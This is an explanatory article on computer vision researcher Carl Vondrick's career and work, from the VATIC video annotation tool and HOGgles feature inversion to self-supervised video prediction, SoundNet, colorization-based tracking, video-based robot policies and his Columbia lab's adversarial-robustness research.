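# Carl Vondrick: career and research in computer vision, from MIT to Columbia

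## Education, posts and first work on labelling video

Carl Vondrick is a computer vision researcher at Columbia University in New York. Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are, and what the people in it are doing. Much of Vondrick's research concerns models that learn from unlabelled video, but he began with tools that help people label video cheaply. On his homepage, he also describes himself as a researcher at Apple and mentions a 2024 award for young researchers and senior posts at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

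Vondrick (2024), in a curriculum vitae dated March 14 of that year, gives these degrees and posts:

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Bachelor's in computer science, University of California, Irvine; adviser Deva Ramanan |
| 2013 | Master's, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); adviser Antonio Torralba |
| 2017 | PhD, MIT, with the thesis "Predictive Vision"; adviser Antonio Torralba |
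| June 2017 to April 2019 | Research scientist, Google |
| July 2018 to December 2022 | Assistant professor, Columbia |
| February 2022 to 2024 | Visiting AI faculty, Cruise, a self-driving car company |
| December 2022 to 2023 | Research design consultant, Snap, the company behind Snapchat |
| January to August 2023 | Associate professor, Columbia |
| Since September 2023 | YM Associate Professor, Columbia (a named chair) |

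The Google and Columbia posts overlapped between July 2018 and April 2019.

### Why labels are the bottleneck

Most vision models of the early 2010s learned from examples to which people had added annotations, or labels, such as a box drawn around a car. A training program adjusts the model until its output agrees with the labels. Researchers train object detectors this way to find and name objects in an image. To get from the pixels to an answer, the model uses a representation, a list of numbers calculated from the image. Engineers used to design these numbers, which they called features, by hand, but neural networks learn them.

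By 2010 labels for still images had become cheap. Researchers built large image collections such as ImageNet by posting pictures on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers offer small paid tasks to anyone who wants them. There was nothing comparable for video. Vondrick, Patterson and Ramanan (2012), in *Efficiently Scaling Up Crowdsourced Video Annotation*, attributed this to the need to label video frame by frame. At 30 frames a second, one minute of video with ten people in it needs 18,000 boxes. VIRAT, a surveillance dataset that their tool helped to label, contains 27 hours of video and over three million frames, some with hundreds of objects. Vondrick and Ramanan (2011), in *Video Annotation and Tracking with Active Learning*, reported that labelling it cost $15,000 and took eight months.

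Unlabelled video costs almost nothing compared with video that people have annotated. It can be used for self-supervised learning, which trains a model on a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as predicting the next frame. Vondrick tried to make labelling cheaper at Irvine and later turned to self-supervised learning at MIT.

### VATIC: draw a few boxes, compute the rest

VATIC (Video Annotation Tool from Irvine, California) runs in a web browser. A worker plays a short clip, which pauses at fixed intervals on frames called key frames. On each key frame, the worker moves a box to fit the object. Software then calculates where the box belongs on the frames in between.

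The simplest way to do this is linear interpolation. Write a box $b$ as four numbers, the positions of its left, right, top and bottom edges. If the worker draws $b_0$ on one key frame and $b_T$ on the next, $T$ frames later, the box $t$ frames after the first is

$$b_t = \frac{T-t}{T}\,b_0 + \frac{t}{T}\,b_T$$

The 2012 paper prints the two weights in the wrong order. Suppose key frames come every 30 frames, and the left edge of a car's box is at pixel 100 on frame 0 and at pixel 160 on frame 30. On frame 10, the formula gives 20/30 × 100 + 10/30 × 160 = 120. In a clip that runs from frame 0 to frame 300, the worker draws 11 boxes, on frames 0, 30, 60 and so on, instead of 301.

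Assuming constant speed in a straight line works for a cruising car but not for a basketball player who stops and turns, so Vondrick and colleagues wrote a tracker for such cases. The program first trains a small classifier for that one object, using the drawn boxes as positive examples and many other boxes from the same frames as negative ones. It then finds the path from one drawn box to the next with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is higher when the image inside the path's boxes fits the classifier badly and when the box jumps between frames. The penalty for a bad fit is capped, so a few frames in which another player hides the object do not rule out an otherwise good path. With $K$ possible positions on each of $T$ frames, there are $K^T$ paths, too many to try. Dynamic programming avoids this by keeping only the lowest-penalty way of reaching each position on each frame. That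 takes on the order of $TK^2$ steps, and a further shortcut reduces it to $TK$.

Most annotation tools at the time let people choose their own key frames, so they could label often when the motion was complicated and seldom when it was simple. The Irvine group timed eight people on three clips, using both this scheme and key frames at fixed intervals. Fixed intervals cut the average time from 538 to 348 seconds on a clip of actors walking about, by 17% on parking-lot footage, and by only 4% on basketball. People choosing their own frames were poor at guessing what the interpolation would do, so they watched the clip repeatedly to correct it. The basketball figure means little, because all eight people were faster with whichever scheme they used second, presumably because they had learned the clip. The clip of actors gives better evidence, because three of the four people who used fixed intervals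 first were still faster that way, even though they already knew the clip when they chose their own frames.

A smaller study, with four workers, compared labelling one object at a time with labelling everything at once. All four preferred one at a time. Only one of them finished the all-at-once version when marking the joints of a human body. In basketball video, two of the four were quicker labelling everything at once.

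Finding people who could do the work was harder than building the interface. Vondrick, Ramanan and Patterson presented the first version of the system in *Efficiently Scaling Up Video Annotation with Crowdsourced Marketplaces* (2010), while Vondrick was an undergraduate. It split the labelling into micro-tasks, following the usual advice on crowd work. By 2012 the group had given this up because, when different workers labelled different objects, they copied mistakes already on the screen and small errors spread. Instead, each worker labelled every object in a clip of about ten seconds. Neighboring clips overlapped by about a second, and software used the overlap to join the tracks.

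New workers first labelled a test clip, without being told it was a test, and the group compared their work with labels it knew to be correct. Those who failed could try again as often as they liked, but none of their work entered the dataset. The group had earlier rejected bad work, which ruined its reputation. One student at an Ivy League university threatened to go to the ethics board over 20 cents. After that, the group accepted and paid for all the work it received. It paid 5 cents per object per clip for VIRAT, 15 cents for basketball players and 50 cents for the ball.

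Vondrick and colleagues counted a computed box as an error when it overlapped the worker's box by less than half. On VIRAT's cars, one click per thousand frames was enough to hold the error at 10%, while the hardest footage needed a click about every fifth frame for the best result. Labelling every frame of a two-hour basketball game by hand would have cost $5,947, but key frames and linear interpolation gave high-quality tracks of the players for about $350. The tracker helped on easier footage, athletic drills and VIRAT, but made no difference for the basketball, which is hidden behind someone's arm for much of the game. All these figures used the workers' labels as the reference, so mistakes in those labels would not show up as errors.

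The group also proposed judging trackers by the total cost of computer time and human work. On the basketball game, at a tolerated error of 30%, a tracker with finer features used $10.20 of computer time, compared with $3.40 for a coarser one. But the finer tracker needed fewer human clicks, so its total cost was $69.67 rather than $86.64. By the usual measure, how long a tracker runs before it loses its object, both lasted fractions of a second.

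Other researchers adopted the tool, helped by the project's homepage, vatic's *Video Annotation Tool from Irvine, California*, which offered the code free under an open license. *Okutama-Action* (2017), a dataset of human actions filmed from the air, was labelled in VATIC at ten frames a second and interpolated to thirty. VATIC's longest-lived descendant is probably CVAT, a widely used open-source annotation program. According to CVAT, the company that now sells services around the program, two Intel engineers started in January 2017 by extending VATIC, and their team released the result in June 2018. In their own account, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *CVAT*, the developers name interpolation between key frames as one of the great ideas they found in VATIC. Better methods have since appeared. *Efficient video annotation with visual interpolation and frame selection guidance* (2020) reports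 a 33% speedup over VATIC at equal quality, although that comparison estimates annotation time from earlier measurements.

### Letting software choose the next frame

Labelling frames at fixed intervals worked better than letting people choose which frames to label, but it wastes clicks. A parked car needs only one box for as long as it stays parked, while a player scrambling for the ball needs many. Vondrick and Ramanan turned to active learning, in which the program picks which example a person should label next.

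Ideally the program would request the frame whose label brings the computed track closest to the truth. It cannot, because the truth is what the worker has yet to supply. The two researchers substituted a quantity that the program can calculate, the amount by which an answer would be expected to change the current track. The procedure goes like this:

1. The worker draws a box on one frame, and the tracker computes its best path through the clip.
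2. For every position $i$ on every frame $t$, the program finds the cheapest path that passes through that position as well as through the boxes already drawn. The cheaper the path, the higher the probability $P(b_t^i)$ that the worker would put the box there.
3. The program measures how far that path departs from the current one, summed over all frames. Call this $\Delta I(b_t^i)$.
4. It requests the frame with the largest expected change:

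$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i P(b_t^i)\,\Delta I(b_t^i)$$

5. The worker labels that frame, the classifier retrains with the new example, and the cycle repeats until no frame promises much change. In practice the money usually runs out first.

Step 2 involves many positions and paths, but dynamic programming finds all the answers together in one pass forward through the clip and one backward.

In a synthetic example from the paper, two nearly identical rectangles circle a point in opposite directions and meet every 20 frames. After each meeting, the tracker cannot tell whether they passed through each other or bounced. A label at the moment of contact does not resolve this, and fixed intervals can land on exactly those moments. The program instead requests labels for frames where the rectangles are apart, and needs 7 clicks where fixed intervals may need 13. When a white rectangle is on a white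 background, the image gives no information about its position, so the program requests the midpoint and the labels end up at roughly fixed intervals.

On real footage, Vondrick and Ramanan reported that they could label VIRAT for a tenth of its original cost, and that accuracy on basketball rose by close to 5% for the same number of clicks. In their talk slides, they projected that labelling VIRAT would take $1,500 and 24 days instead of $15,000 and eight months. Both projections are exactly a tenth of the original figures. The test covered a few thousand of the three million frames and counted a box as correct at 30% overlap, a looser standard than the 50% used for VATIC.

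The comparison also calls for caution because it held the number of clicks equal, and the group's own user studies had shown that fewer clicks don't always mean less working time. People who chose their own key frames could get by with fewer boxes but still took longer. If the program sends a worker from frame 212 to frame 40, the worker may have to rewatch the clip to know which player is which. The 2012 paper lists the interface for active learning as an unsolved problem.

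### HOGgles: what a detector has to work with

At MIT, Vondrick turned from labels to the detectors trained on them. These detectors made strange mistakes. For example, the deformable parts model, one of the best of the period, marked a patch of sea water as a car with high confidence. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) turned the features back into pictures to find out whether the fault was in the training data, the learning algorithm or the features. The paper is early work in interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally and why it gives the output it does.

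The features were histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which VATIC's tracker also used. To compute them, a program divides the image into small squares, typically 8 by 8 pixels, and tallies the directions in which brightness changes within each. The result omits color, absolute brightness and the exact position of an edge within its square. Many different images therefore produce the same numbers, so no formula can recover the original.

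The MIT group's solution was a pair of dictionaries. One, $U$, holds roughly a thousand small image patterns. The other, $V$, holds a matching HOG pattern for each. A program learns the two together from about a million examples, under the condition that the same recipe of coefficients $\alpha$ must rebuild both the image $x$ and its features $y$:

$$x = U\alpha, \qquad y = V\alpha$$

To invert a new set of features $y$, the program searches for a weighted sum of a few entries in the feature dictionary $V$ that reproduces $y$, then applies the same weights to the matching image patterns in $U$. If the features are 0.7 of entry 12 plus 0.3 of entry 85, the picture is 0.7 of image pattern 12 plus 0.3 of image pattern 85. Learning the dictionaries took a few hours, and each inversion took under two seconds.

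To test whether the pictures were recognizable, the group showed 2,000 of them to Mechanical Turk workers, three per picture, and asked which of 20 kinds of object each one contained. Random guessing would score 5%. People got 38.3% right with the paired dictionaries and 19.1% with researchers' usual diagram of HOG, which is made of small strokes. MIT doctoral students in computer vision, who saw such diagrams regularly, scored 23.3% with them. A simpler method that averages similar-looking image patches matched the original pixels more closely, but people scored only 28.2% with it, so pixel similarity was a poor guide to whether people could recognize the object.

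When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of the detector's most confident false alarms, the sea water looked like a car, and others looked like people and chairs. The detector's decisions were reasonable given those features. The group concluded that for these errors "the features are to blame", and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them.

That conclusion needs some care, because the inversion method also fills in typical details from its dictionary. A color version of the method gave grass and sky the right colors, although HOG stores no color. A picture may look like a car partly for the same reason.

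In a second, more direct experiment, the group had people do the detector's job by sorting about 5,000 image windows per category from the HOG pictures alone. Twenty-five people judged each window. The group measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when real objects are ranked above false alarms.

| Category | People, HOG pictures | Detector, HOG features | People, original photos |
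|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | not tested |

The chair row is the strongest evidence against the features, because people's nearly perfect score on photographs drops to 0.63 when they see only HOG. On cats, however, people beat the detector by a wide margin using the same information, which leaves room for a better learning algorithm. People are also not the perfect learners that the argument assumes, since they lost to the detector on cars and on persons. The group suspected that they lost on persons because humans readily see people in abstract shapes. The researchers thought that HOG could still yield slightly better performance, but that large gains would need better features.

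The large gains came from features that were learned rather than designed by hand. In the journal version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) credited recent advances in recognition to learning with richer features. They also applied their inversion method to AlexNet, a deep neural network that had learned its own representation from labelled images. The resulting pictures were blurry but kept rough shapes and colors. Deep networks have since replaced HOG in object detection.

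## Learning from unlabelled video: prediction, sound and color

AlexNet's features depended on labelled images. During his doctorate, Vondrick looked for training signals already present in video. In his thesis, *Predictive vision* (2017), he set out to build programs that anticipate what happens next in an image or video. He argued that labels are a poor way to teach this because the knowledge involved is vast and potentially ambiguous. For example, nobody could list everything that might happen when two people walk toward each other with open arms. But a video of them records what did happen, along with the sound and colors, and any of these can serve as the target for self-supervised learning.

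Vondrick helped build four systems that learn from unlabelled video, three at MIT and one at Google. The video generator and the color-based tracker learned almost entirely from raw video, while the action forecaster and the sound network also relied on networks trained on labelled photographs.

### Forecasting the next second

Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2015), in *Anticipating Visual Representations from Unlabeled Video*, trained a network to predict from a single frame how AlexNet would represent the frame one second later. This representation consists of the 4,096 numbers in AlexNet's last hidden layer. They chose it because forecasting every pixel is hard, and forecasting a category such as "handshake" requires labels. A classifier that recognizes handshakes from AlexNet's representation can then work on the forecast too. They presented the work in 2016 at CVPR, a leading computer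 vision conference.

Write $x_t$ for the frame at time $t$, $\phi$ for AlexNet's representation and $g$ for the new network, whose adjustable weights are $\omega$. Training looks for the weights that minimize the squared distance between the forecast and the representation of the later frame:

$$\min_\omega \sum_t \left\| g(x_t;\omega) - \phi(x_{t+\Delta}) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the one-second gap. AlexNet computes $\phi$ for the later frame automatically, so nobody has to label the video.

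Minimizing squared distance works poorly when a scene could end in more than one way. If half of all similar scenes end in a hug and half in a handshake, the single prediction with the lowest error is the average of the two representations, which may resemble neither. Vondrick and his co-authors therefore gave the network three outputs, each predicting a possible future. Each training video shows only one outcome and doesn't indicate which output should learn to predict it. They first assigned frames to outputs at random and trained each output on its own frames. They then reassigned each frame to the output whose prediction was closest, and repeated the cycle several times.

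The group trained the program on more than 600 hours of television shows from YouTube. For the test, it used 300 labelled television clips of people shaking hands, high-fiving, hugging or kissing. The program had to name each action from one frame taken a second before the action began. The group also used part of this labelled set to train the final classifier.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
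| Borrowing the future of the most similar frame in the television collection | 34.9% |
| Classifier trained only on the labelled clips | 36.2% |
| Forecast representation, one future | 40.0% |
| Forecast representation, three futures | 43.3% |
| One person, on average | 71.7% |
| Majority vote of 12 people | 85.8% |

Accuracy was about seven points higher than with the older methods, but it varied by about five points from one split of the clips to another. Two other results show that the network had captured little of the future. Its forecasts were only 6% closer to the true later representation than a copy of the present one was. When the group trained the final classifier on real frames and applied it to the forecasts, accuracy fell to 35.4%, no better than without any unlabelled video. The gain appeared only after the classifier had also trained on forecasts and adjusted to their errors.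 The network may have learned to pick out signs of a coming action in the present frame more than to predict the next frame.

The results of a second test were more favorable to the method. Using video from cameras that people wore at home, it forecast which of 14 kinds of object would appear five seconds later. Its mean average precision was 10.7%, compared with 8.2% for a method that recognized the type of room and 1.2% for chance. In this test, the classifier did not need to train on forecasts.

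Researchers have continued to predict representations since this system. Meta's V-JEPA models, for example, learn the representation together with the prediction, so they do not need one from a network trained on labelled images. Another project, at Columbia, used hyperbolic geometry to express how uncertain a forecast is.

### Generating a second of video

A program that could generate the pixels of a video would have to represent how things move. In *Generating Videos with Scene Dynamics* (2016), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba built a program that turns 100 random numbers into a clip of 32 frames, each 64 by 64 pixels, lasting a little over a second.

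Comparing a generated clip with a real one pixel by pixel would bring back the averaging problem: the safest clip is a blur of all the likely ones. The MIT group used adversarial training instead, a method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced for images in 2014. It trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ makes a clip from random numbers $z$, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a clip is real:

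$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over real clips $x$ in the first term and over random inputs $z$ in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total, by rating real clips near 1 and generated clips near 0, and adjusts the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a generated clip a probability of 0.1 of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If the generator improves until the rating is 0.9, the term drops to log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training alternates between the two networks, so the standard of realism rises as the clips improve.

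In most videos from a steady camera, only a few things move. The group built this into the generator by having it produce a moving foreground $f$, a single still background $b$ and a mask $m$ that blends them:

$$G(z) = m(z) \odot f(z) + (1 - m(z)) \odot b(z)$$

The sign $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the mask at some pixel is 0.9, the foreground brightness is 200 and the background brightness is 50, the pixel's brightness in the clip is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. A small penalty on the mask pushes the generator to use the background where possible.

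The data came from more than two million Flickr videos, totaling over 5,000 hours, which the group stabilized with software to remove camera shake. For the generation tests, the group used a scene classifier to select videos of beaches, golf courses, train stations and babies in hospital rooms, and trained a separate generator for each type of scene. Only this selection step relied on labels, because the classifier had been trained on labelled photographs.

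About 150 Mechanical Turk workers made more than 13,000 comparisons between pairs of clips, choosing the more realistic clip each time. They preferred the masked generator to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, in 82% of pairs, and to real video in 18%. Careless clicking explains little of the 18%, since workers chose the autoencoder over real video only 3% of the time. The mask contributed little. The masked generator won 53% of pairs against an otherwise similar generator without a mask, and it lost on clips of trains.

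In the generated videos, waves broke on beaches and trains moved along their tracks, but people often looked like blobs. When the group adapted the system to continue a still photograph, the result rarely matched what had happened next, and objects changed color or vanished.

Vondrick and colleagues also retrained the discriminator to recognize 101 human actions in labelled clips. It reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for the same network starting from random weights. With an eighth of the labels, it matched the random-start network trained on all of them. A network that had first learned from labelled images scored 91.4%, so in 2016 unlabelled video was still a weak substitute for labelled images.

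Diffusion models have replaced adversarial training for video. In Google's Veo 2, for example, a transformer learns to remove noise from compressed video, then generates a video by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The blobs are gone, but generators have made less progress in learning how the world behaves, as researchers had hoped they would. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) tested Sora, Runway, Stable Video Diffusion and three other generators. The models' understanding of physics was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked, although they passed some of the tests.

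### SoundNet: pictures as labels for sound

By 2016, sound recognition had fallen behind image recognition, partly because it lacked large labelled datasets. *SoundNet* (Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba, 2016) addressed this shortage by using the fact that a video's picture and sound record the same event. Yusuf Aytar and Vondrick contributed equally to the work.

Two existing image networks look at the frames of a video. One outputs probabilities for objects, such as dogs, and the other for scenes, such as beaches. SoundNet receives only the raw sound wave and learns to output the same probabilities. With $y_i$ for the frames of video $i$, $x_i$ for its sound, $g_k$ for the image networks and $f_k$ for SoundNet's matching outputs, training minimizes

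$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(g_k(y_i)\,\|\,f_k(x_i)\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The second formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are only two scenes, and the image network gives 0.8 to "beach" and 0.2 to "street". If SoundNet gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. If SoundNet also gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is zero.

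The group trained SoundNet on two million Flickr videos containing more than a year of sound. Many sounds, such as a sneeze, match no category in the image networks. For the tests, Aytar and his co-authors therefore discarded SoundNet's output layer and trained a simple classifier on the representation from an earlier layer, using a small number of labelled recordings.

| Test | Best earlier method | SoundNet | People |
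|---|---|---|---|
| DCASE, 10 kinds of place | 78% | 88% | not given |
| ESC-50, 50 kinds of sound | 64.5% | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| ESC-10, 10 kinds of sound | 81.0% | 92.2% | 95.7% |

The DCASE test has only 100 recordings, so the ten-point gain amounts to ten recordings. The ESC-50 result is more reliable. An autoencoder trained to rebuild the sound of the same unlabelled videos scored only 39.9% on ESC-50. A large amount of audio was therefore not enough in that case, and much of what SoundNet learned came from the image networks. Those networks had been trained with millions of human labels on photographs, which SoundNet in effect reused for sound.

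Unlabelled video also made deeper networks practical. Trained on the labelled recordings alone, an eight-layer network reached 51.1% and a five-layer one 65.0%, probably because the deeper network memorized the small training set. With unlabelled video, the eight-layer version reached 72.9% and the five-layer version 66.1%. SoundNet's mistakes are often easy to understand by ear. For example, it confused laughter with hens, and footsteps with knocks on a door.

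Larger collections of labelled sound later removed much of the need for this indirect method. Transformers trained on AudioSet, Google's labelled collection of YouTube clips, have passed 95% on ESC-50, well above the human score in the table.

### Tracking by copying colors

VATIC's tracker had to train a new classifier for every object. At Google, Vondrick returned to tracking with a network that learns to track objects in general, without labels. In *Tracking Emerges by Colorizing Videos*, Vondrick, Shrivastava and colleagues (2018) converted videos to grayscale and trained a network to restore one frame's color by copying the original colors of three earlier frames.

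The network computes a representation of 64 numbers for each location in each gray frame. Write $f_i$ for the representation of location $i$ in a reference frame, $c_i$ for its color, and $f_j$ for the representation of location $j$ in the frame that needs color. The predicted color $y_j$ is a weighted average of the reference colors:

$$y_j = \sum_i A_{ij}\,c_i, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f_i^T f_j)}{\sum_k \exp(f_k^T f_j)}$$

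The product $f_i^T f_j$ is large when the two representations are similar, and the fraction turns these scores into weights that add up to one.

Suppose a reference frame has only two pixels, one red and one blue, and a pixel in the new frame has a similarity of 2 with the red one and 0 with the blue one. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12, so the predicted color is 88% red and 12% blue. If the new pixel is red, training makes its representation more like the red pixel's and less like the blue one's.

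To track an object, the program uses the same weights but copies labels instead of colors. If someone marks the first pixel as "dog" and the second as "background", the formula gives the new pixel an 88% chance of belonging to the dog. In use, the group sharpened the weights by doubling every similarity score, which raises 88% to 98%. The program then passes the labels from frame to frame. The same network can follow outlines or the joints of a body with no further training.

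The network learns to track because it can color a frame only by copying colors from an earlier one. It cannot color grass green just because grass is usually green. Things generally keep their color as they move, so the reliable strategy is to copy from where the same thing was before. This does not fully explain the tracking, because if two people wear white coats, copying from the wrong coat still gives the right color. The training objective neither forces the network to tell the two people apart nor prevents it from doing so, but in practice it often did. On test videos with two to five objects, it scored 31.0 for overlap with the true outlines, against 19.1 for optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between frames.

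The training data were 300,000 YouTube videos from a collection called Kinetics, with the labels removed. The main test was DAVIS 2017, in which a program receives the outlines of objects in the first frame and must follow those objects through the video.

| Method | Overlap with true outline |
|---|---|
| Leave the first outline in place | 22.1 |
| Optical flow | 26.7 |
| Color copying | 34.6 |
| Best methods trained on labels | 55.1 |

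The tracker also followed body joints. It tied with optical flow at 45.2% by a strict standard and scored 69.6% by a looser one, compared with 62.9% for optical flow and 64.5% for assuming the joints stayed where they started.

The tracker trained on colorization lost small objects and fine detail. Like optical flow, it had the most trouble with objects that changed size as they moved nearer or farther away. Once a body joint disappeared behind something, the tracker could not recover it. Color can also be misleading, for instance when someone turns on a green light. Vondrick and colleagues found that tracking and coloring tended to fail together, with an odds ratio of 2.3, compared with 1 if the failures were unrelated. They concluded that better colorization would improve tracking further.

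Models trained on labelled data have remained better at outlining objects. Meta's SAM 2, a widely used later model, learned from a very large collection of outlines. But researchers still build trackers from networks trained for other tasks. *Point Prompting* (2025) describes a method that puts a colored marker on a point, has an existing video diffusion model regenerate the video, and follows the marker through the result.

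### From seconds to recipes, robots and mental images

While at Google, Vondrick also worked on *VideoBERT* (Sun, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which predicts events over the course of a recipe. The team cut 312,000 cooking videos into 1.5-second clips and sorted them into 20,736 groups, or "visual words". They combined these with words from the narration, hid some of both kinds, and trained the language model BERT to fill the gaps. Given a bowl of flour and cocoa powder, the model predicted an oven and then a brownie or a cupcake. The clips' features came from a network trained on labelled actions, so VideoBERT also depended on labels. According to *Survey* (2021), a review of the field, it was the first model to train a transformer on video and language together. Vision-language models that learn from far more data have since replaced it.

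Vondrick's Columbia group has gone back to generating video, this time to control robots. In *Video Generators are Robot Policies*, Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues (2025) began with Stable Video Diffusion, a model already trained on a large collection of videos. They trained it further to turn a camera image and a written instruction into a video of a robot doing the task. A second, smaller network converts the generator's internal representation into gripper movements.

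Liang and colleagues' main finding is that most of the skill comes from the video model. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each, the system succeeded 63% of the time. The best competing method reached 57% with 3,000 computer-generated demonstrations per task. When they left out the training on robot videos, success fell to 9%. In another test, the smaller network learned movements for only 12 of the tasks, yet the system generalized well to the other 12, where a standard method had very little success. The video model had been trained on videos of all 24, so those 12 tasks were new only to the smaller network.

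Results with a real robot were less consistent. The robot put an M&M into a cup in nine of ten trials with unfamiliar objects, but in only two of ten when the table was an unfamiliar color. Generating one short video also took about nine seconds on a data-center chip, which is slow for a robot that has to react.

*Do multimodal models imagine electric sheep?* (2026) extends the interest in prediction to mental imagery in models that handle both images and text. Such a model might solve a visual puzzle by forming intermediate pictures, much as a person imagines turning an object around. Other groups' results from the same year cast doubt on this. Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MentisOculi*, found that visual aids of this kind generally failed to improve reasoning. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, corrupted the internal representations that serve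 as mental pictures in some models, and the answers barely changed because the models had largely not been using them. After training that made models use these representations, visual reasoning improved on nine benchmarks.

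## The Columbia lab: Chengzhi Mao, Dídac Surís and Sachit Menon

At Columbia, Vondrick and his students kept working on prediction and unlabelled data. They also studied how to stop a model from failing on slightly altered input and how to let people check why it gave an answer. Vondrick had last pursued the second question with HOGgles. Chengzhi Mao, Dídac Surís and Sachit Menon did much of this work. The dates and co-advisers below come from Vondrick's 2024 curriculum vitae, and the current positions come from the three researchers' homepages.

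| Student | Doctoral study at Columbia | Co-adviser | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengzhi Mao | Fall 2018 to summer 2023 | Junfeng Yang | Assistant professor, Rutgers University |
| Dídac Surís | Began fall 2019; expected to finish in spring 2024, and has since finished | None listed | Research scientist, Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Sachit Menon | Began fall 2020; expected to finish in spring 2025 | None listed | PhD student, according to his homepage |

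Mao stayed in the lab as a postdoctoral researcher in the fall of 2023 and also lists earlier posts at McGill University, the Montreal institute Mila and Google. At Meta, Surís was a core contributor to *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the outlining model SAM 2. Menon took leave from the PhD to work on video understanding at Google DeepMind. The lab's other doctoral students in early 2024 were Mia Chiquier, Basile Van Hoorick, Ruoshi Liu, Arjun Mani, Purva Tendulkar and Sruthi Sudhakar.

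### Forecasts that become more general when the model is unsure

Vondrick's forecaster at MIT had used three outputs to avoid averaging incompatible futures. In *Learning the Predictability of the Future* (2021), Surís, Liu and Vondrick instead looked for a space in which the average would be a meaningful prediction. For example, a model that cannot predict whether two people will hug or shake hands can still predict that they will greet each other.

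They used hyperbolic space, which they represented as the inside of a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

The denominator approaches zero near the edge of the ball, so distances there become very large. Space grows quickly toward the edge, much as the number of branches grows toward the outside of a tree. Specific actions can spread out near the edge, with general categories closer to the center.

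Suppose two possible actions both lie 0.9 from the center, in directions 90 degrees apart. The point halfway between them, measured by hyperbolic distance, is 0.41 from the center. If the actions are similar and their directions differ by only 20 degrees, the halfway point is 0.81 from the center. In flat space, the two halfway points would be 0.64 and 0.89 from the center. Hyperbolic averaging therefore pulls a forecast toward the center when the possible futures have little in common, and the forecast's distance from the center measures confidence.

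During training, the network saw the start of an unlabelled video and predicted the representation of a later part. The objective rewarded predictions that were closer to the video's real continuation than to clips from other videos. Surís and his co-authors found that the network learned a hierarchy of actions without being given one.

A conventional classifier can also fall back on a general answer by adding up the probabilities of "hug", "handshake" and "high five", but someone first has to specify which actions belong together. The hyperbolic model learns the grouping from video, although people still need some labels to identify what a region of the space represents.

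### Repairing an image before classifying it

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a model get it wrong. The usual defense is to train the model on such examples, but one fixed model then has to handle every attack. In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021), Mao, Chiquier and colleagues instead tried to undo the damage to each image when it arrived.

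An attacker who knows the right label can search for the small change that most increases the classifier's error. The defender cannot run that search backward, because the defender doesn't know the label. Mao and his co-authors noticed that attacks on a classifier also disturb a self-supervised task, which needs no label. In this task, a network should give similar representations to two altered copies of one image, and dissimilar ones to copies of different images. For a matching pair $i$ and $j$, the loss is

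$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z$ is a representation, $\cos$ measures the similarity of two of them, the sum runs over the matching copy and the copies of other images, and $\tau$ is 0.2. With one matching copy at similarity 0.9 and one foreign copy at 0.1, the loss is 0.02. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss rises to 0.31. The repair tries to bring it back down:

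1. Add a little random noise to the incoming image, whether or not anyone has attacked it.
2. Make cropped and recolored copies of it, and of some other images, and compute the loss.
3. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved more than 16 brightness levels out of 255 from where it started, pull it back to that limit. The attacker's own limit was 8.
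5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 40 rounds, then classify the result.

The group added this step to classifiers that already had adversarial training. The best of them had the following accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Attack | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | 62.30% | 64.64% |
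| Carlini–Wagner, 200 steps | 60.90% | 63.83% |
| AutoAttack | 60.22% | 67.79% |

AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, did the most harm to the bare classifier and the least to the repaired one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues explained this odd result in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). When AutoAttack fails to fool the classifier, it returns the original image. Mao and colleagues had attacked the bare classifier and then passed the resulting images to the repair, so most of the "attacked" images in that test were clean.

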